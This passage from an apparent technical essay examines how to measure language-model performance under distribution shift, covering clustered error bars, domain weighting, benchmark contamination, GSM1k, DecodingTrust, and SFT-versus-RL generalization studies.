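
The intervals come from the usual formula, which treats all 100 problems as unrelated. They stay about 13 to 14 points wide in every row, while the true uncertainty more than triples. About three-quarters of the variance in success lies between templates, so a second version of a template adds little information.

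Qiu corrected the intervals using the share of variance between sources, ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). With V problems per source, an interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), which is 2.77 for ten problems per source and the estimated ρ of 0.74. This correction raised the share of intervals that contained the true score to 93–98% for the three concentrated designs. Qiu estimated ρ from 15 other questions. When the uncertainty was instead estimated by repeatedly resampling whole templates from the ten themselves, only 85% of intervals contained the true score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulations with several questions about each passage of text, where only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping had the right coverage across sample sizes.

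Concentration mattered less in Qiu's other main example, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Typically only about 3% of the variance in outcomes lay between projects, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random. But even a small ρ matters when test sets are large. With ρ = 0.034 and 1,000 examples from each source, the score's variance is about 35 times as high as with the same number of unrelated examples.

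Testing a few domains is enough when Q contains no others. If Q contains M domains and the tester draws m of them without replacement, Qiu's version of the formula multiplies the between-domain term by (1 − m/M), which is zero when the tester covers all of them. For example, a company whose classifier will only ever label four kinds of text can test all four and weight the results by frequency. This doesn't work for general-purpose language models, because their inputs aren't limited to a few domains.

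The formula can also give an error bar for the BOSS sentiment score if we pretend that the three chosen sets are random draws. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so the standard error of the mean is 8.9 points. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, or about ±38 points, so the mean accuracy over Q could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. If we ignore the variation between domains and use only the listed test-set sizes, the interval is only about ±1 point, the kind of precision suggested by leaderboards that report two decimal places.

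Even ±38 points understates the uncertainty. The calculation accounts for chance in which domains are drawn, but not for a tester's preference for sets with low scores. Adding more sets chosen the same way would not remove that bias. The factor of 4.3 also assumes that risks are normally distributed across domains, which three values are too few to check. Treating all six candidates as random draws gives ±23 points. If the standard deviation between domains is about 20 points, an interval of ±5 points requires more than 60 domains.

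Comparing two models is easier if the tester uses the same domains for both, since a hard domain tends to raise both risks. Suppose again that Q covers thousands of websites, with the error rates of A and B in the same proportions as before. The difference between the two models' risks then has a standard deviation of 8.6 points from site to site, compared with 12.3 if each model were tested on separate sites. A's true advantage is 2.7 points, and the tester needs about 39 sites or more for a 95% interval to extend less than that on each side, even with unlimited texts from each site. Most suites have fewer test sets than this, so a lead of two or three points on their means is weak evidence about R_Q.

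### What makes scores comparable

An average of scores estimates R_Q only if every score measures the same loss. GLUE-X averages accuracies with correlations, so its average is not the expected value of any single loss. But the domains can differ in difficulty. If a model makes more errors on tweets because tweets are difficult, those errors belong in the average risk.

Whether to adjust for the number of classes is a harder question. Guessing gets 50% on IMDb, which has two classes, and 33% on SST, which has three. A tester could rescale each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, which would put IMDb at 85 and SST at 63. Rescaling helps show how much a model has learned, but the rescaled scores no longer estimate how often users get a wrong answer.

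Preparing the data can also change what a score measures. Yuan and colleagues left out two- and four-star reviews and balanced the classes, so the Yelp score measures accuracy on clear-cut opinions in equal proportions. Accuracy on the natural mix of Yelp reviews could be higher or lower. For named entity recognition, they had to map between different sets of categories. In the legal data set, all legal entities count as "miscellaneous", so a low score there may partly reflect mismatched categories rather than difficulty with legal text.

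### Where Q could come from

Yu and colleagues stress that any work on out-of-distribution generalization must make assumptions about the types and degrees of shift, because no model can generalize to test data that have nothing in common with its training data. Choosing Q makes those assumptions explicit. There are at least three places to look for Q.

One is the judgement of people who know an application, who can list the domains it will encounter, including ones that don't exist yet, and guess their frequencies. Their answer depends on whose risk they are estimating. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that in medical imaging, Q could describe either the possible changes to one hospital's set-up or the range of hospitals that might use a system. A hospital would probably care about the first and a manufacturer about the second, and the same model could have quite different average risks under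 the two.

Large text corpora are another source of weights, with the advantage that anyone can count the words in each domain. Paloma's ordinary perplexity uses such weights, though its creators set most of the sample sizes themselves. But a corpus contains what people publish, and people ask language models for other things. For example, requests to shorten an email are common in chatbot conversations but rare on web pages.

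Logs of real use come closest to the definition, since they contain real inputs in their actual proportions. But they are often private, cover only one service, rarely include correct answers, and describe past use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested how much the age of the data matters, using 19 open models and 12 data sets with dated examples. Recent scores were better than the mean of all past scores at predicting a model's performance in the near future and at identifying which model would do best. If Q drifts, adding old test data can make an estimate worse even though it narrows the error bars.

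### Real prompts as domains

LENS, the framework of Seegmiller and Preum, shows what domains from logs can look like. The data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. People got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use what they typed. Seegmiller and Preum kept the 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and the first answer in each. They then divided the prompts in three ways:

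- by time, into 12 equal periods between April 2023 and May 2024;
- by user group, into eight groups based on when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day;
- by location, into nine places, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

This gave 192 pairs of a training domain and a different test domain. For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on the training domain and a second, the "oracle", on the test domain. When the domains were time periods, the oracle trained on every period up to and including the test period. Both models answered 100 held-out prompts from the test domain, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column of the table gives MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

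| What differs | Pairs | Losses to the oracle (%) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Similarity (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.61 |
| Location | 72 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.05 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as a 73% average loss. The figure is the average share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. Two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons at the rate of ties in the first row, so the shift in time hurt the models' performance only a little.

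The 73% figure also depends on the mix of pairs. It would be closer to 44% for a service whose users stay the same but whose training data grow old, and closer to 88% for one that expands to new places. The three kinds of shift get roughly equal weight, which nothing in the logs justifies. The logs could be used to weight pairs within each kind, for example by each location's share of the prompts, but LENS uses the same number of test prompts for every pair.

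There are also far fewer domains than pairs. The 72 location pairs come from nine places, and the 56 user-group pairs come from eight groups. For location, m in the variance formula is therefore closer to nine than to 72.

Measured similarity does not predict the losses across the three kinds of shift. User groups resemble each other slightly more than periods do, yet models lost twice as often across user groups as across periods. This is partly because a model trained on the first three periods shares that data with its oracle, while models for different user groups have no such overlap. The oracles may also have had an advantage because some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but an oracle could still have trained on near copies of its test prompts. Losing 87% of comparisons and winning 2% is a very large gap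 between two models with the same base, so the test would be worth repeating without such templates.

### If nobody knows Q

A sceptic could object that Q is unknowable, so nobody can measure an average over it, even though the formula is precise. Eastwood and colleagues partly agree, writing that Q is often unknown and that the set of all possible domains may be hard even to define.

Quantile risk can be estimated without describing Q, but still requires random draws from it. If a tester's domains are mostly easy, both the quantiles and the mean will be too low. A table of risks by domain at least lets readers apply their own weights.

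A tester can also try many possible weights and check whether the conclusion holds. Average risk is a weighted sum, so its extremes are easy to calculate. In the example, A has a lower average risk than B as long as each of the four weights is off by less than 7.5 percentage points. If errors of exactly that size all go against A, the weights are 32.5% for product reviews, 22.5% for film reviews, 27.5% for tweets and 17.5% for dialect posts, and both models have an average risk of 17.25%. Someone who trusts the weights to within five points can therefore rank the models without knowing Q exactly, but someone who trusts them only to within ten points can't. This seems the most practical reply, though it works only for domains that the tester has thought of and has data for.

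A more ambitious reply is to treat the shift itself as random. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, suppose that many small flaws in the collection of data raise or lower the probability of different kinds of data, with no tendency in any particular direction. A mean measured on such data has two errors, one from the limited sample and one from the shift. Under a symmetry assumption, the variance of the measured mean is

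(δ²/n) × (variance of one observation),

where δ = 1 if there is no shift. If δ is 2, confidence intervals have to be twice as wide as usual. The useful part of the result is that δ is the same for every quantity one could measure on the data. An analyst can therefore estimate it from a single data set, by calculating one quantity in several reasonable ways and seeing how much the answers disagree.

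*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) extends the model to several data sets, each a random distortion of the same target distribution. The shifts are "dense" because every part of the distribution changes a little, including the correct answers for given inputs, so methods that rely on some part staying fixed, such as P(y | x) in covariate shift, do not apply. Unlike the worst-case approach, the model assumes extreme shifts are unlikely.

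The extended model also allows correlated distortions, which matters for benchmarks because test sets often share sources, annotators or instructions. If every pair of test sets has correlation c, the between-domain part of the variance becomes τ²(1 + (m − 1)c)/m, which never falls below cτ². With c = 0.5, any number of such test sets reduces this part of the variance no more than two independent ones would.

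The evidence for these models comes from other fields. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found the predicted correlations between some human tissues in gene-activity data. They also predicted incomes in Texas and Washington from data on California and Puerto Rico. Their method of weighting the two sources kept the error low after they added Puerto Rico to the training data, and it did better than weighting all people equally. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) reports better predictions for the placement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands and for an early-childhood programme in the United States.

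Sentiment data sets look like a poor fit for random-shift models. The six BOSS candidates have a standard deviation of about 22 points around a mean accuracy of 75%. Random sampling alone would produce that much variation if each data set contained only four texts. A shift of that size is hard to describe as a sum of many small changes. The assumption that shifts have no preferred direction also fails for test sets chosen because models do badly on them. Random-shift models might work better for small differences, such as those between two batches of reviews from the same website.

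### Mild and strong shifts

Shifts vary in strength as well as type, but a test set usually captures only one strength. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) examined what testing at a single strength misses. They added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits and trained networks on clean digits and digits with the lowest level of noise, using ordinary pooling and more than 20 methods for domain generalization. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the models that did best at level 4 for each method.

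| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, pooling | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

A test at level 4 would rank CAD slightly above Mixup, but at level 5 Mixup leads by more than five points. If users' images were all at level 4 or 5, Mixup would have the lower average risk if more than one image in seven was at level 5. The two ResNet-50 models, which are much larger networks, score almost the same at first but are more than 20 points apart at higher levels. Li and colleagues also found that training on strongly shifted images protected against all milder shifts in some tasks but had little effect or did harm in others.

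These results are for images, and noise can wipe out the details of a digit in a way that has no exact counterpart in text. LENS offers some evidence for language, because the time between training and testing measures the strength of the shift. The models tended to lose more often as this gap grew. One Qwen model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of comparisons and won 30% on a test period four steps later, a wider margin than the average for time shifts. How often each gap occurs depends on how often the developer retrains the model, so two developers with the same users can face different versions of Q.

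## What counts as out of distribution for a model trained on the web

The strength of a shift is its distance from the training distribution, so measuring it requires specifying that distribution. For the T5 classifier, it was 30,000 Amazon reviews. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of web text, then from example conversations and human ratings, and most developers don't publish any of this data.

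Tamang and colleagues formally define test data as out-of-distribution when their joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs from that of the training data. For a model trained on the web, almost any test set meets this definition. A set of product reviews, for example, differs from the web as a whole because the web also contains recipes and court rulings.

Measures of distance have the same problem. Suppose product reviews make up a share w of the training text and nothing else in it resembles a review. The measure d₁ from the first section is then 2(1 − w). If w is 0.1%, d₁ is 1.998, compared with 2 if the training text contained no reviews. Yet if the training text is a trillion words long, 0.1% of it is a billion words of reviews, far more than T5's fine-tuning data contained.

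The presence of reviews in the training text guarantees very little either. Losses can't be negative, so the training risk is at least w times the risk on reviews, which gives

R_reviews(f) ≤ R_train(f) / w.

When w is 0.1% and the training risk is 1%, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be useful. A model can do well on its training text overall but badly on a rare part of it.

One could instead reserve "out-of-distribution" for kinds of text that never occur in training. That is closer to what most people mean, but checking whether a kind of text qualifies requires the training text, and the web has at least a little of most kinds of writing.

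### Three candidates for the training distribution

The training distribution could be the pretraining text, the instruction and preference data used afterwards, or the examples in the prompt. The prompt examples influence the answer without changing the model's parameters. For example, a chatbot might have to label a tweet from 2015 as positive, neutral or negative, given a prompt containing five labelled Amazon reviews. Its pretraining text might have included many tweets, while its instruction data included sentiment questions about reviews but none about tweets.

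| Reference distribution | Is the tweet in-distribution? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes, in the loose sense that tweets are common in it |
| Instruction and preference data | No, because the sentiment questions concern reviews |
| Examples in the prompt | No, but it would be if the examples were tweets |

A question about last week's news might be in distribution for the instruction data but out of distribution for the pretraining data. It could look just like the instruction questions while asking about events that no pretraining text describes.

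Researchers have used all three. Seegmiller and Preum define shift relative to the prompts used in instruction fine-tuning. They compare pairs of models that share a base model, so the loss rates measure only the effect of the instruction data. The choice of definition also affects who can reduce the shift. A user can replace the examples in a prompt within seconds, and anyone with an open model can fine-tune it on new instructions, but few organizations can repeat the pretraining.

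### Data sets released after the cut-off

When ChatGPT appeared, researchers knew only that its training text ran to 2021, so Wang, Hu and colleagues chose two data sets released in 2022. The first contains about 205,000 product reviews from Flipkart, of which they kept the 331 with a length between 150 and 160. The second, DDXPlus, contains records of synthetic patients, each with age, sex, symptoms and answers to a doctor's questions. They sampled 100 patients, translated the records from French and asked each model to choose from a list of about 50 diagnoses.

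The table gives F1 scores, which here measure classification quality on a scale from 0 to 100, for some of the ten models.

| Model | Flipkart reviews | DDXPlus diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

On the reviews, ChatGPT only tied with DeBERTa-L, a model with 435 million parameters. The six best models were within 3.3 points of each other, and the margin of error for an accuracy near 60% on 331 texts is about five points. On the diagnoses, the OpenAI models clearly beat most of the others, but ChatGPT's 0.6-point lead over text-davinci-003 on 100 patients is meaningless.

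Some of the reviews also have doubtful labels. One of the published examples begins "worst product dont buy" and then describes smoke coming out of the product. Its official label is positive, so ChatGPT's answer of "negative" counted as an error.

Wang, Hu and colleagues concede that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet and that their data might not be out-of-distribution for ChatGPT at all. They suggest calling the data "out-of-example", since these particular items were not in the training data. Their remaining argument is that the data are newer than the training text. But a data set's contents can be older than its release date, and a review in a 2022 collection could have been online for years.

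### Old styles and new events

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to create text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were unlikely to have seen. They argued that existing data sets were unsuitable because nobody outside OpenAI knew which styles the training text covered. They used a program to rewrite 872 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, in other styles. They then tested the March 2023 versions of both models with no examples in the prompt, with eight ordinary film reviews, and with eight reviews rewritten in the same style as the test sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

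| Style of test sentences | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, ordinary examples | GPT-3.5, same style | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, ordinary examples | GPT-4, same style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 90.7 | – | 94.4 | 95.9 | – |
| Tweet | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Shakespeare | 64.6 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Bible | 63.1 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
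| Romantic poetry | 69.3 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 89.2 |

The tweets are a rough control. Tweets are common online, so a drop on them probably comes from the rewriting itself, which can blur the opinion in a sentence. Without examples, GPT-4 lost about 4 points on tweets and another 7 on Biblical English, while GPT-3.5 lost about 8 and another 18. The rewriting could still cause part of the additional loss on Biblical English, if the program garbles more sentences when it imitates the Bible. Human scores on the rewritten sentences would help settle this.

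*DecodingTrust* treats the older styles as out-of-distribution because they have few sources and differ greatly from modern English. But the Bible and Shakespeare's plays are among the most widely copied texts in English. The web probably lacks film reviews written in the style of the Bible, so the test is better described as a test of unfamiliar combinations of style and subject.

The table also shows that the prompt matters as a reference distribution. GPT-3.5 scored 6 to 7 points higher with examples in the matching old style than with ordinary examples. GPT-4 scored only about 1 point higher, so the stronger model needed less help to apply the task to an unfamiliar style.

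A separate test covered events after the training cut-off. Wang, Chen and colleagues used 855 multiple-choice questions about news from 2020 and 263 about news from January to March 2023. They counted refusals separately, since a model should refuse to answer when it lacks information about an event.

| Model and year of the news | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 73.5 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
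| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 44.5 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 20.2 | 72.6 | 7.2 |

GPT-4's share of correct answers fell by 57 points, but its share of wrong answers hardly changed, because it refused most of the questions it could not answer. The 0-or-1 loss counts refusals as errors, so by that measure GPT-3.5 did much better on the 2023 questions. If a refusal has a loss of 0.3, as in the earlier example, GPT-4 does slightly better, with an average loss of 29.0% against 30.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 does better when the refusal loss is above about 0.34.

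With "I don't know" added to the options, GPT-4 refused 89% of the 2023 questions, but also 37% of the 2020 questions. Its share of correct answers on the 2020 questions fell from 77% to 61%.

These results describe models from early 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) calls *DecodingTrust* and a later suite, TrustLLM, snapshots. The news questions are also no longer a reliable test of unknown events, since a model trained on a later copy of the web may well have read about the events of early 2023. Researchers have since worked around the missing training data mainly by writing tests that no model can have seen or by training models themselves.

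### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. It concerns particular items, whereas being out of distribution depends on the kind of text. A new arithmetic problem is uncontaminated even if the model was trained on millions like it, and a problem from an obscure field is contaminated if its solution was posted online and included in the training data.

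A simple formula shows the effect on a score. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is a, that a share c of the test items are contaminated, and that the model gets a fraction m of those right. The measured accuracy is

(1 − c)a + cm = a + c(m − a).

Memorizing the answers to a fifth of the test raises a model's score from 60% to 68% if its true accuracy is 60%, but only from 95% to 96% if its true accuracy is 95%. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models the most, and even heavy contamination can be hard to detect from a strong model's score.

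Developers often try to prevent contamination by removing training documents that share long sequences of words with a benchmark. This misses paraphrases and translations. Some also remove documents whose vectors are close to those of test items, which catches more paraphrases, but they have to decide how close a document must be to be removed.

### Writing a new test

The most direct remedy is to write new items and keep them private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write problems of the same style and difficulty without help from language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those also passed a quality audit. The researchers then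 removed problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, leaving the 1,205 problems that make up GSM1k.

A drop in scores is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder, so Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
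- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they chose as models with no GSM8K problems in their training data, did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is especially useful because the new problems could be equally hard for people but harder for language models. However, the capable models were too new to use for this check, and weak models that fail most problems on both sets would not reveal a moderate difference in difficulty.

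The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models of the time showed little or no drop. Each set has over 1,200 problems, so the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points for a model with around 70% accuracy. A small drop in a single model could therefore be due to chance, but a pattern across a whole family is more convincing.

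Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have a larger drop, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This is consistent with some models having partly memorized the test, but the correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained.

They offer two explanations for the small drops of the best models. The developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They favor the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorization, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A third possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a score near 95% has little room to be inflated. Models that had memorized problems could still reason,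 since Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

GSM1k was meant to draw new problems from the same distribution as GSM8k, so it differs from the original in fewer ways than most out-of-distribution tests do. The drop in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k is therefore a correction to the in-distribution score. Writing new problems covers much more of the range of possible school problems than changing the numbers in old ones, but each further test takes as much work as the first.

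Private tests are also useful only for a limited time. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to companies to test their models, and had to trust the companies not to train on them. They promised to publish GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95% accuracy, or by June 2025 at the latest. After that, a high score on GSM1k could come from training on its problems, as it could with GSM8K.

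### Dated tests and searchable training text

A tester can also keep adding items and score each model only on those written after its training ended. For mathematics this works well, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the year. For news or politics, the score on new items can fall for several reasons at once:

old score − new score = effect of contamination + effect of changes over time + difference in difficulty.

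One model's scores can't separate the three. Testing several models with different cut-off dates on the same items would show more, because item difficulty would be the same for all of them. The cut-off is also imprecise, because fine-tuning may use text much newer than the pretraining text, and a search tool can bring in anything published up to the moment of the question.

If the training text is public, a tester can search it for test items, or remove overlapping documents before training a model, as Paloma does. The tester can also use the text to estimate w, the share of each kind of writing, which is more informative than a yes or no. But a search for exact matches would miss a translated copy, and a tester who finds a similar passage still doesn't know whether it helped the model.

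### Training a model on known data

The only way to know the training distribution completely is to create it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on strings of letters, using two kinds of operation. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write the result of each step.

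The models got 100% of the problems completely right when the test used the same combinations as the training data, but almost none right on new combinations, as the table shows.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
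| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

The models applied the nearest combination from their training. Asked to rotate APPLE twice, a model correctly writes NCCYR but then shifts it to get CCYRN instead of rotating it back to APPLE. The last two rows show the opposite failure, in which a model rotates and shifts in the wrong order but still gets the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data.

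They also report a score of 0% for models that had seen only rotate–rotate and then had to use shift. This result is little evidence about reasoning, because no learner trained from scratch on these strings alone could work out what "shift" means. The first two rows of the table are better evidence, because those models had seen both operations. But they had seen them in only three combinations, which did little to encourage them to treat the operations as separate parts. Training on thousands of operations in many combinations would encourage this much more strongly.

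Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the training length. Models trained only on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. However, adding a small amount of new data fixed much of the problem. The model could generally learn an unseen combination quickly when examples of it made up only 0.00015 of the data, which would be about 69 examples in a set of all 456,976 four-letter strings.

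Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on the test risk. For a loss between 0 and B and n training examples, it is

R_test(f) ≤ R̂_train(f) + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where R̂_train is the average training loss and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of examples. The quantity 2Δ is the measure d₁ again, applied to inputs and outputs together, so the bound exceeds B and is uninformative once Δ reaches one half. As an upper limit, it also can't show that a model will fail. And it has no term for the complexity of the model, which it would need for a model chosen by fitting those same n examples.

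To check their results on ordinary language models, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the artificial strings and saw similar trends. They acknowledge that these strings lack the variety of natural language and that nobody can measure how far a test is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

Later experiments have produced less bleak results. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a small model on problems that take at most four steps, rewarding correct final answers. The model also solved problems that take up to 11 steps, but this depends on the training data including enough simple problems. The two studies differ in both task and training method, so comparing them doesn't show which explains the different results.

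*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models that process both text and images on planning routes around lakes on a map. All of them did worse on unfamiliar maps, especially when the start and goal were further apart than in training. But the size of the drop depended on the format of the written reasoning, and it was smaller when each training map came with several solutions. A failure on a new length or combination may therefore reflect how the training examples present the steps as well as which problems they cover.

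### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The controlled experiments concern a single stage of training. After pretraining, developers of large models usually choose between two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or an automatic check.

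*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared the stages of training on human preferences. RL generalized better to out-of-distribution inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but it made the model's outputs less varied.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the contrast sharper by changing a rule between training and testing. In a card game, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gives compass directions in training and relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. The prompt always states the current rule. SFT and RL both started from the same 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. The table shows results under the unseen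 rule, as the percentage of card games won and the percentage of single navigation steps that are correct.

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

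RL on one rule improved performance on the other in all four cases, though only by 3 to 4 points in the card game. Supervised fine-tuning made performance on the other rule worse every time. But Chu and colleagues found that RL still needed some supervised fine-tuning beforehand to stabilize the answer format.

The new rules are out-of-distribution only relative to the training data for these tasks. The pretraining text surely contained directions such as "left", and the model got 80.8% of the steps right before further training. After fine-tuning it got only 1.3% right, which means that fine-tuning suppressed an ability the model already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it criticizes many such comparisons for testing whether a model retains old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones. It also points out that the experiments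 differ in important conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues did not include long written reasoning in the fine-tuning examples.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame fixed prompts for much of the failure of supervised fine-tuning to generalize. If every training example states the same rule in the same words, a model can ignore the rule and still reproduce every answer. When they varied the instructions during fine-tuning, the models followed unseen variants without losing accuracy on familiar ones. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat RL on their benchmarks.

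This is another form of the shortcut problem from the earlier sections. The rule never varied in Chu and colleagues' training data, so a model could ignore it without penalty. In terms of average risk, their training set had many examples but only one domain, and more examples of the same rule could not make up for that. This does not explain why RL suffered less from the same limitation.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the cause in the loss. Fine-tuning minimizes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer. The gradient of this loss is −(1/p) times the gradient of p, so the least expected tokens have the most influence. Wu and colleagues multiply the loss by p, treated as a constant, which cancels the factor 1/p. This one-line change improved results on several difficult benchmarks in mathematics and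 programming. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead filters the fine-tuning data to try to close the gap for models that handle images.

The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorizes and RL generalizes holds for some training set-ups but not in general. Two models with the same pretraining can perform very differently on the same unseen variant of a task, so "trained on the web" does not fully describe a model's training distribution.

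### Whether the term is still useful

One could argue that "out-of-distribution" no longer means anything for large models. In 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues raised the possibility that developers were solving the problem by adding the missing data to the training set. If the training text covers nearly everything people write about, then nearly every request is at least loosely in-distribution, and the old contrast between reviews and tweets is of little use for evaluating a model pretrained on both.

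The web seems to cover most broad subjects and sources, but it covers dates and combinations much less well. No training set contains next year's events. And 1,000 subjects, 100 styles and 100 tasks give 10 million combinations, most of which hardly anybody has written about. New tasks are partly new combinations, as when a user asks for a familiar calculation under an invented rule.

But a new combination is not necessarily difficult. GPT-4 labelled 83% of the film reviews in Biblical English correctly, while the models trained only on strings of letters could not repeat an operation they had learned. Calling both tests out-of-distribution does not predict either result, so a tester has to measure the drop in performance. The label is more informative when it includes the reference distribution, as in "out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data".

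The average risk does not depend on what counts as out of distribution. Its formula contains Q and the distribution of each domain, but no training distribution. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly defines the risk of a model that reasons in steps for any test distribution, including one that shares no inputs with the training data. A tester who has fresh items from the right domains can therefore estimate the average risk of a model whose training data are secret. A developer needs the training distribution to learn why a model fails in some domain and what data would fix the failure.

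## Is robustness more than accuracy?

The average risk falls with every additional correct answer, whatever the reason for it, so a model can become more robust by this definition just by becoming more capable. Many researchers want "robustness" to mean only how well a model withstands a shift, given how well it performs without the shift. They measure this with two other quantities, and all three can rank the same models differently.

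### Three formulas

Let acc_ID(f) be a model's accuracy on in-distribution test data and acc_OOD(f) its mean accuracy over the out-of-distribution domains, weighted by Q. With the 0-or-1 loss, and with the training domain left out of Q, the three quantities are

average risk: R_Q(f) = 1 − acc_OOD(f),

ID–OOD gap: G(f) = acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f),

effective robustness: ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

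Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard models against each other and fitted a line, so a model above the line has positive effective robustness. The line fits best on a transformed scale:

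β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and expit is its inverse.

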